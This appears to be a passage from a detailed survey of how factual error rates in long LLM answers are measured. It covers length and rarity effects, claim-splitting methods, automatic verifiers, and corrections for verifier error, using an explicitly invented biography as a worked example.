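Not every study finds that longer texts have higher error rates. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues in which longer descriptions did not lead to more hallucinations. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions within long stories written by models and found that the number rose roughly in proportion to length, so longer stories did not clearly have more contradictions per page. The correlation between length and contradictions was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are only indirect evidence about biographies or reports, because a contradiction within a story is not a false claim about the world.

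In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic, and the shortest replies led to the most errors. When the original reply was under 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the original, depending on the model. When the original was over 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. Mistral's precision was 65% on the short replies and 88% on the long ones. This fits with facts exhaustion, since the errors came when a model had to add material it had not been given. But adding material need not lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to short replies, and its precision stayed between 90% and 95% at every length.

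Comparing long and short answers can also mislead if they answer different questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often identified them as well as more elaborate methods did. A hard question might make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong, in which case asking for a shorter answer would not reduce errors. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by requesting different lengths for the same subject.

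### Rare subjects

Zhao and colleagues found a higher error rate in 100-word biographies (5.5%) than in 500-word descriptions of another kind of subject (3.1%). The kind of subject therefore affected the error rate more than a fivefold increase in length did.

One likely reason is that many of the people are obscure. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that precision fell as the people became more obscure, for all three systems they tested, including one that searched the web. Sadi and colleagues cite two other studies from that year that found lower accuracy for people and things that rarely appear in a model's training data. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays would predict this pattern. The 2023 systems and their error rates are obsolete, but benchmark designers still use rare subjects to make tests harder.

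A more recent comparison shows how difficult it is to isolate rarity. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 short factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models got 57.4% of their attempted answers wrong on specialist questions and 34.0% on general ones. The gap was 21 to 25 points for every model. An earlier release of the study evidently gave higher figures, 65.5% and 43.3%, which *From Architecture to Output* still quotes. The researchers later found that their raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and relabeled 247 replies.

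These totals include versions of the questions from which the researchers had removed a key name. The error rates for the complete questions were as follows.

| Source of the questions | Group | Attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general | 18.4% |
| MMLU, high-school geography | general | 64.4% |
| TruthfulQA | specialist | 45.3% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | specialist | 58.3% |
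| MMLU, professional law (two questions) | specialist | 55.6% |

High-school geography, a "general" subject, has the highest error rate, partly because 14 of the MMLU questions required the model to choose among options that were missing from the prompt. Without those questions, the error rates are 54.5% for specialist questions and 28.6% for general ones, a slightly larger gap than before. But 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out popular misconceptions and are not necessarily about rare subjects. The models did worse on the specialist questions, but the study does not show that rarity was the reason.

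About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so readers can't assume that a model will sound less certain on subjects unfamiliar to it.

### Domain and task

Error rates also differ between broad fields. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, 49.7% of responses about Islamic knowledge contained a hallucination, compared with 47.5% for geography, 46.4% for science and 35.3% for history. This ranking may not hold for other languages, models or sets of questions. The rate can also vary within a field, as it does in law between courts and jurisdictions.

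Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tested 16 models on several tasks, including biographies and long answers to questions, and found that a model's score on one task did not necessarily correlate with its score on another. A ranking based on biographies is therefore weak evidence about which model will write the most reliable legal memo or history essay.

Their score is a form of F1@K, however, so it depends on the number of supported claims in an answer as well as the number of wrong ones. They set K separately for each task, at the median number of claims in the models' answers. A model that writes full biographies but short answers to questions could rank lower on the questions without making more mistakes. A reader would need to compare precision separately to learn whether errors caused the drop.

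Tasks also differ in how many checkable claims the answers contain. Song and colleagues counted these claims in GPT-4's answers and found an average of 2.08 per sentence in biographies, 1.71 in simple explanations and 0.03 in creative stories. If 5% of the claims were wrong in each case, a 30-sentence biography would contain about three errors and a simple explanation of the same length between two and three, but only about one story in twenty of that length would contain an error.

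Many requests fall outside these tests. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined real requests for information from chatbot users and found that 60% called for a comparison, advice, a judgment or some other analysis rather than a simple fact. Its own factuality test covers only the simple questions. An answer about whether to take out a certain loan can give bad advice even if every checkable fact in it is correct.

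### Which details fail most

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, biography sections of 200 words had a precision of about 92.5% for careers. Precision averaged 88.3% for the pair of sections on early life and career, and 85.4% for the pair on early life and personal life. If each section made about the same number of claims, precision was about 84% for early life and 87% for personal life. Claims about early life would then be wrong or unsupported about twice as often as claims about careers. Claims about early life are also harder to verify, so the difference in actual accuracy may be smaller.

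In medicine, errors often involve numbers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested answers based on European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and experts confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations. Of these, 42.4% involved numeric thresholds, 23.7% the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% a fabricated attribution. Most of the errors therefore changed a detail of a real recommendation. These may be harder to notice than wholly invented recommendations, because the rest of the text is familiar and correct.

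These percentages are shares of all errors, not error rates for each kind of detail. Cardiology guidelines contain many thresholds, so numbers could account for most errors even if a model's error rate were lower for numbers than for attributions. To find which details are least reliable, an evaluator would have to count the correct numbers, dates, names and references as well as the wrong ones. The cardiology study also shows why experts need to review the errors. Of the automatic checker's 606 flags, only 284 pointed to real hallucinations, and 235 were the checker's own mistakes.

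A reference can have wrong citation details, or it can cite a source that doesn't support the claim (misgrounding). *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found invented citation details throughout a model's answers to scholarly questions, but the experts who read the answers rarely noticed them. One expert caught an error only because it was in the expert's own name. Experts found many more hallucinations when they had a list of error types to look for.

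*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of misgrounding. A model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the error, so a check of references has to include what the source contains.

### Current error rates for long answers

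GPT-4o is now an old model, and its error rates should not be used to estimate those of current models, which do much better on familiar subjects. Fan and colleagues report that models in the GPT-5 family get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, even without web search. The researchers attribute this low rate partly to the prompts, most of which are about subjects covered extensively on the web.

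The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks follow-up questions. Half of the questions about research papers concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2, using its reasoning mode and web search, also had a rate of about 30%.

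HalluHard requires a citation for each factual claim and counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source does not support the claim. A true statement with a bad citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so these rates do not measure the share of statements that are false. For programming questions, the benchmark scores each response as a whole, so the overall average mixes claim-level and response-level rates. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its verdicts about whether the source supported the claim, and the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

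The error rate rose in later turns of the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to earlier errors carrying over. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of errors carrying over within single biographies, although errors have more opportunity to spread in a conversation. The rate could also have risen because follow-up questions asked for increasingly specific details and the model ran out of facts it knew reliably (facts exhaustion).

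Web search may help less with ordinary questions. Ceron and colleagues tested three leading models on questions from real users, and search did not consistently improve the answers. They judged fairness and safety as well as factual accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about error rates. Still, models can probably answer many ordinary questions from memory, while HalluHard questions require specific sources. The benefit of search therefore has to be measured on the kind of question the reader intends to ask.

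Companies' own figures reflect everyday use more closely, but they are hard to compare over time. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), cites a Mashable report that puts the model's hallucination rate at 10.9% and adds that it is lower with web browsing. The two accounts are compatible if the 5.8% comes from tests with browsing.

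Aigazine also lists GPT-5 Thinking, with errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. OpenAI's earlier chart, described in the first section, gave 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for the same model. The claim-level rate in the newer figures is about a quarter of the earlier one, but the response-level rate is about 50% higher. A change in the model's accuracy would normally move both rates in the same direction, so the difference more likely comes from a change in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits answers into claims. Comparing the earlier 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement.

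The 4.2% hallucination rate mentioned in the first section for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably doesn't measure factual errors about the world. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it under the heading of alignment as the result of an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. Elsewhere, the announcement describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two scores differ by almost exactly that factor, which suggests that the benchmark measures false statements by the model about what it can do. If so, the 4.2% rate doesn't measure the accuracy of a biography or a report.

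The system card for Astra includes a test of factual errors, which uses the user-flagged conversations described in the first section. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on these and is less likely to repeat the mistake that the user flagged. The improvement is largest when the models spend little time reasoning.

A newer model can also give more wrong answers than the one it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions the models must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The older model is safer for readers who can't check every answer, though the extra correct answers may be worth having for those who can.

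## Splitting a text into claims

Every claim-level error rate depends on how the text was split into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues split the same biographies with six methods, and the biographies' factual precision changed with the method. The number of claims faithful to the source text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography.

### Two sentences, step by step

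The second and third sentences of the invented biography of Ilse Varga are an example: "She studied at the Technical University of Budapest and designed the Karas Bridge, which opened in 1958 and won the Kessler Medal. She disliked lecturing."

The evaluator first selects what can be checked and drops the rest, such as opinions and advice. Both sentences stay. The second is borderline, but a letter or a colleague's memoir could show that Varga disliked lecturing. The evaluator would drop a judgment such as "she was a dull lecturer". The table shows the other three steps.

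| After splitting | After resolving references | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| She studied at the Technical University of Budapest | Ilse Varga studied at the Technical University of Budapest | kept |
| She designed a bridge | Ilse Varga designed a bridge | removed |
| She designed the Karas Bridge | Ilse Varga designed the Karas Bridge | kept |
| It opened in 1958 | The Karas Bridge opened in 1958 | kept |
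| It won the Kessler Medal | The Karas Bridge won the Kessler Medal | kept |
| She disliked lecturing | Ilse Varga disliked lecturing | kept |

Without the rewriting in the middle column (decontextualization), a verifier would have to look up "It opened in 1958" not knowing what opened. The claim that Varga designed a bridge is removed because it follows from the claim about the Karas Bridge, and keeping both would count one fact twice.

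The order of the steps can vary. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) got its best results when the model resolved references in a separate step before splitting the text. Leaving that step out, or asking the model to do it silently, gave worse results. The paper scored claims by their word overlap with human-written claims, which is a crude measure. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that word overlap treats "large" and "big" as different.

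### What the main methods fix

In FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, a model breaks each sentence separately into independent facts. This allows partial credit for a sentence that is partly right, but the method has no step for selecting claims or resolving references. Song and colleagues found that it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the actor.

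SAFE, the method from *Long-form factuality in large language models*, uses almost the same splitting prompt and adds two steps. A model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also discarded useful claims. They estimated that the instructions for the two added steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at 2024 prices. SAFE still splits everything, including opinions, into small claims. From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

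VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The model receives each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve references during extraction, without a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims to judge which had more checkable and less uncheckable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments.

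Keeping the modifiers makes each claim larger, so one wrong detail lowers the score more. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats this as one claim, so the whole claim fails if only the year is wrong. TriQua checks the core fact together with its two qualifiers but scores the three parts separately, so a wrong year would leave a score of two-thirds. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore with the same model. The human scores were based on small atomic facts, which favors a method that also counts small units.

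*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which adds a check for ambiguity. In one example, a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model. Errors in those sentences don't affect the score, so an evaluator who uses Claimify should report how many sentences it discarded. The method also requires several model calls per sentence, and it may fail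 to detect missing information, such as the date in "The unemployment rate decreased in California".

### How splitting changes the score

The full Varga biography has a factual precision of 50% (five of ten claims). One of the five supported claims is the true statement that Varga designed the Karas Bridge. A program that splits very finely could turn this statement into five claims:

- Varga designed the Karas Bridge.
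- Varga designed a bridge.
- Varga designed something.
- The Karas Bridge is a bridge.
- The Karas Bridge had a designer.

The encyclopedia supports all five. The biography now has nine supported claims out of fourteen, so its precision has risen to 64% although the text is the same. Splitting an unsupported claim can lower precision. If the program split the claim about the Kessler Medal into three (the medal exists, the bridge won it, the bridge won a medal), precision would fall from 50% to five out of twelve, or 42%.

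Splitting a text more finely doesn't change its precision, the share of its claims that are supported, if supported and unsupported claims are split to the same degree. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored ordinary biographies by the model Mistral 7B using FActScore's splitting and a much finer method by Wanner and colleagues. Precision was 54.0% with one and 53.9% with the other.

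A model can still inflate its score by writing trivial or repetitive claims itself. Jiang and colleagues raised Mistral 7B's FActScore precision to 83.0% by training it to state the obvious, and to 78.0% by training it to repeat itself.

Their remedy is a filter that keeps only claims that don't follow from one another and prefers the most informative ones. It measures how informative a claim is by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts about the subject:

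> informativeness of a claim = −log P(claim | a trivial fact, such as "Varga is a person")

The calculation uses whichever trivial fact makes the claim most probable. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. In the bridge example, the filter should keep only the claim that Varga designed the Karas Bridge, which would return precision to 50%. In the experiment, the filter lowered the score for ordinary biographies only slightly, to 49.6%, but cut the score for obvious ones to 36.2% and for repetitive ones to 21.9%.

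### Relations lost in splitting

Splitting can also make a false sentence look true. Suppose the biography said that the city closed the Karas Bridge because its cables had corroded. A program might extract the claims that the city closed the bridge and that the cables had corroded. Both could be true even if the city closed the bridge to build a tram line. The evaluator would record two supported claims and miss the false explanation. Splitting can lose the order of events in the same way. "Varga became a professor after designing the bridge" might become "Varga became a professor" and "Varga designed the bridge", which would both be true even if she had become a professor first.

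Leaving out a condition changes the meaning of a claim. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer which said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast.

The researchers had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from models' answers to real users' prompts. These reviewers judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% lacked a condition and 38% contained an ambiguous reference. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 relations per answer, such as causes and sequences in time.

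VeriFact starts with SAFE's claims and compares them with the original text. Three models check for incomplete claims and missing relations, and further model calls repair the claims or add new ones. On answers chosen because SAFE handled them badly, VeriFact reduced the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% to 22.5% and the average number of missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o judged these results and was also one of the three checking models, which may have favored VeriFact. However, a version that used only the other two models still reduced incomplete claims to 26.3%.

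When people completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were. The extra model calls make VeriFact expensive to run, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that it may be too slow for real-time use.

A cheaper option is to have the model list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, as Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) do in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, their instructions led to slightly less accurate verdicts than VeriScore's (an F1 score of about 69.2% against 69.8%). Their method outperformed VeriScore, at 71.75%, only after they trained the model to split texts in a way that suited the verifier. However, four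 of their six tests used biographies, which contain few causes or conditions that splitting could lose.

### Checking the extracted claims

Researchers usually evaluate extraction by asking whether each claim follows from the text (faithfulness), whether the claims include everything checkable (coverage), and whether each claim contains enough context. Some also reward splitting as finely as possible. Wanner and colleagues rank methods by the number of faithful claims they produce, so the five claims about the Karas Bridge would rank above the single one. Metropolitansky and Larson reject this criterion because splitting has no natural end point. For example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could eventually yield the claim "California exists".

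They compared four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, using GPT-4o to extract and judge the claims. One of the methods, DnD, splits and decontextualizes sentences in one step.

| Method | Claims | Faithful to the text | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
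| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost all faithful, but they omit nearly half of the checkable details. If the omitted details are wrong more often than the rest, the measured precision will be too high. SAFE and DnD include most of the checkable details but also keep most of the uncheckable ones, which a verifier is likely to mark as unsupported. Claimify has the best balance, in large part because it removes uncheckable material before splitting. Without that step, its combined coverage score fell from 83.7% to 54.4%.

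Context is harder to measure because a claim can be clear and still mislead a verifier. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a verifier might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, adding context exposed a misleading verdict for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the method. Some of the verdicts may have changed because the two searches found different evidence.

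The problem looks much smaller when people simply read the claims, because they would not flag one like "John Smith supports government regulations." In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found only one that misstated the source and 13 (3.2%) that were unclear without the surrounding text.

The accuracy of claim extraction also depends on the subject matter. *TriQua* tested a method that reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object. One model used as a judge rated 99.5% of the claims extracted from biographies as faithful to the text, but only 92.9% of those from LongFact answers, which involve more abstract topics. A method that works on biographies therefore needs a separate check before use on legal or scientific reports.

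### When to keep a sentence whole

Splitting makes each check easier but adds opportunities for error, because the program can distort a claim or find the wrong evidence for it. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express this as a comparison:

> Splitting helps if A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here, A is the verifier's accuracy when nothing else goes wrong, *e* is the chance of an error in finding evidence for the whole text, and *E* is the combined chance of errors in splitting the text and in finding evidence for the parts. Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 20%. Splitting would help a verifier that is 60% accurate on whole sentences if its accuracy on the parts were above 71%. A verifier that is 90% accurate on whole sentences would need 107% accuracy on the parts, which is impossible.

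In their experiments, splitting single claims from Wikipedia with FActScore's method reduced a strong verifier's balanced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1% but raised a weaker one's from 54.8% to 56.9%. Balanced accuracy gives each possible verdict equal weight, however rare it is. Splitting was more useful for longer texts. It never helped with single sentences, but dividing nine-sentence inputs into six claims raised the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.73.

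There is little reason to split short statements when a newer model checks them. In *TriQua*, a large 2026 model scored 86.2% when it checked short claims whole and between 81.1% and 85.9% when it split them. That test supplied the evidence, so it doesn't show whether splitting would help a search engine find better sources. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts when each part came with its own evidence, but not when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

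All of these tests ask for one verdict on a whole text. Factual precision always requires some division, but the units can be sentences.

ElementCheck, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), splits a text into sentences and divides only the complicated ones further. It draws a graph of the people, things and dates in a sentence, linking any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, a model checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise the model checks each link, with the full sentence as context, and runs a new search for any link it can't confirm or refute.

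With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck checked an average of 17.5 units per answer and made 26 model calls. VeriScore checked 33.6 units with 45 calls, and SAFE checked 94 with 125. On sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck was about as good as VeriScore at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones (73.8% against 74.4%). It was better when the unsupported sentences also had to be divided into those the evidence contradicted and those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%).

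Checking whole sentences loses detail. In the long sentence about Varga, the university and the opening date are exactly three links apart, through Varga and the bridge, so ElementCheck would check the sentence whole. The encyclopedia supports two of the sentence's four claims and doesn't mention the others, so a single verdict of "not enough evidence" would hide the two that are supported. Whole sentences therefore suit an evaluator who wants to know which passages need attention, while smaller claims are better for estimating how much of a text is wrong.

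Some statements have to be checked in units larger than a sentence. Suppose a report says that a company raised its prices in February, that its sales fell in March, and that the price rise caused the fall. An evaluator can check the first two statements separately but has to judge the third together with the evidence the report gives for it. ElementCheck only partly handles reasoning that runs across sentences, so for now evaluators need to review the argument separately. They should also report the result separately, because counting a false central conclusion as one of a hundred claims would lower precision by only one percentage point.

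## Checking each claim against evidence

After the evaluator splits a text into claims, an automatic verifier writes a search query for each one, retrieves passages, judges whether they support the claim, and assigns a label. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong label.

### One claim, two verdicts

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) traced the claim that "the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015" through two verifiers, VeriScore and their own FaStfact. Both used the claim as a search query.

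VeriScore showed its verifier model only the search engine's snippets, which average about 24 words. The snippets for this claim gave growth rates for single quarters or years but not for 2010 to 2015 as a whole, and the model labeled the claim "not enough evidence".

FaStfact downloaded the full pages, which average about 7,000 words, cut them into passages, and gave the model those whose wording best matched the claim. One passage listed annual phone sales, which rose from 297 million in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. The model calculated growth for each year, found that it ranged from 59% down to 14%, and labeled the claim refuted, as human annotators had.

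The model was right to reject the claim, but its reasoning was poor. It rejected the claim because growth wasn't a steady 27%, although most readers would take "27% annually" as an average. The average was about 37% a year, so the claim is false on that reading too. But by the same reasoning, the model would have rejected a true claim of 37%.

### What "not supported" covers

FaStfact's verifier gives each claim one of five labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, or unverifiable. FaStfact drops the unverifiable claims, which are opinions and vague statements that should not have been extracted. For the final score, it merges refuted claims with those that have conflicting or insufficient evidence. Many evaluations use only two labels from the start, so false claims get the same label as true ones that lack evidence.

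Min and colleagues re-examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For seven others, Wikipedia lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One of these seven was about a major film role, and another was about whether Kang Ji-hwan, a Korean actor, had given money to charity. Inferring from Wikipedia's omission that the claim is false is reasonable for the film role but weak for the donation.

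Grouping refuted claims with claims that lack evidence can greatly change a result. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims they checked, refuted 1.2%, and had too little evidence on 30.5%. If the only labels were "supported" and "not supported", almost a third of the claims would be "not supported". Leaving out the claims without enough evidence would give a precision of 98%. Neither figure measures the share of claims that are true, which could be anywhere from 68% to 99% even if every verdict is correct.

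A later paper on the same project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), reports that the supported share fell from 94% to 56% as the articles moved further from the starting subject, while the refuted share stayed under 2%. It concludes that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but this doesn't follow, because a source that barely mentions a person can't contradict an invented detail about them. In the biography of Ilse Varga, the fictitious Kessler Medal would count as "not enough evidence", just like the true opening date of the bridge. Finding out how many unverifiable claims are false requires researching a random sample of them more thoroughly.

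### Four verifiers compared

FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, checks each claim only against the subject's Wikipedia page. It is fast but misses facts recorded elsewhere. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, a fact that appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

SAFE has a model write five Google queries for each claim, one after another, and reads three snippets from each search. The extra searches often return the same results. SAFE rejected the true claim that *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations because its searches kept returning the phrase "75 wins & 50 nominations", which counts awards of every kind.

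BAFE, the verifier used in the length experiments described earlier, first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page does not support it. For the Google check, it rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, runs one search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. A claim passes if either source supports it, so BAFE should reject fewer true claims than a verifier that uses only one source, but it may accept more false ones.

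FaStfact saves searches by first asking the model that extracts the claims to label them from memory. If the model gives a definite label and assigns it a probability above a set threshold, FaStfact accepts the label. It searches the web for evidence only on the remaining claims.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compares the first three on 786 claims from biographies.

| Verifier | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
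|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | one Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | five Google searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The researchers who designed BAFE made the comparison. The human annotators were three trained students who could use the whole internet, and they all agreed on 685 of the claims.

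This test puts FActScore at a disadvantage because FActScore is designed to measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Some of its verdicts that differed from the students' were correct by that narrower standard. BAFE led SAFE by 38 claims out of 786, and the 786 came from only 18 biographies. Errors cluster within a text, so a different 18 biographies could change the gap noticeably. Wikipedia is also a better source for biographies than for many other kinds of text, so the test favors a verifier that starts with Wikipedia.

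SAFE's own paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, reports a lower agreement rate of 72% with crowdsourced annotators on about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. The 72% therefore reflects the annotators' errors as well as SAFE's, and isn't directly comparable with the 84.5%. If SAFE was also right whenever it agreed with the annotators, its accuracy would be about 93%, but this is probably too high because SAFE and the annotators can make the same mistake.

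Neither comparison included FaStfact. In their own tests, Wan and colleagues found that people agreed with its exact label 85.3% of the time, and 92.9% of the time when the labels were reduced to supported, not supported and irrelevant. On biographies, these rates fell to 68.7% and 87.5%. The annotators were reviewing FaStfact's output, which may have biased them toward its labels. FaStfact used about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE. Its average score on a variant of F1@K was 0.780, close to the human score of 0.792. The scores were this close partly because FaStfact's errors canceled out. It scored biographies 0.155 too high and one set of open-ended answers 0.115 too low.

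### Correcting a score for verifier error

Whether a verifier's mistakes raise or lower the score depends on its sensitivity, the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects. An agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the error.

The claims a verifier accepts are the true ones it accepts correctly and the false ones it accepts by mistake. If *p* is the share of claims that are true, then:

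> observed support = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

> *p* = (observed support + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 accepts 80% of claims. Then *p* is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.65 ÷ 0.75, which is about 87%. For 1,000 claims, the numbers are as follows.

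| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 780 | 87 | 867 |
| False claims | 20 | 113 | 133 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Almost every accepted claim is true, but 87 of the 200 rejected claims are also true. When most claims are true, even a small error rate on true claims produces many wrong rejections.

This verifier's score is too low when more than 60% of the claims are true and too high when fewer are. For example, a text whose claims are all true would score only 90%. The verifier also makes models look more alike than they are. Two models with 95% and 85% true claims would score about 86% and 79%, so a gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.5.

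*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a human audit of VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims. Where both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore had measured a precision of 35% for biographies by the study's base model, a small version of Llama. If the audit's rates applied to those biographies, the evidence would support about 57% of the claims (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the audit combined six models and two kinds of prompt, and the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed. Still, an adjustment of more than 20 points is larger than many published differences between models.

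### When the correction is valid

The correction requires the verifier to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the texts being scored as on the claims used to measure those rates, though the share of true claims can differ. A verifier audited on claims about famous people will probably reject more true claims about obscure people, because it finds less evidence about them. The sensitivity measured in the audit would then be too high.

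The human labels also have to be correct, and they determine what *p* means. If people judged whether Wikipedia supports each claim, *p* is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, not the share that are true. Claims without enough evidence need a consistent rule because the formula allows only two labels. The verifier's sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1; otherwise, it does no better than guessing.

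A verifier can beat guessing and still be too inaccurate for its scores to be usefully corrected. The correction formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A one-point error in the observed score becomes 1.3 points after correction if J is 0.75, and 10 points if J is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a ranking. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. When J differs like this, using one set of error rates for both models can produce a confident estimate that the better one is worse, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Averaging the error rates would not solve the problem. An evaluator comparing two models needs human labels for both, at least until there is evidence that the verifier's error rates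 are similar for each.

### Models that check other models

Most automatic verifiers are language models, so they may have learned the same errors as the model that wrote the text. Retrieved evidence can correct these errors, but FaStfact's first pass uses no evidence, so a common misconception would pass without a search if the verifier rated it as very likely true.

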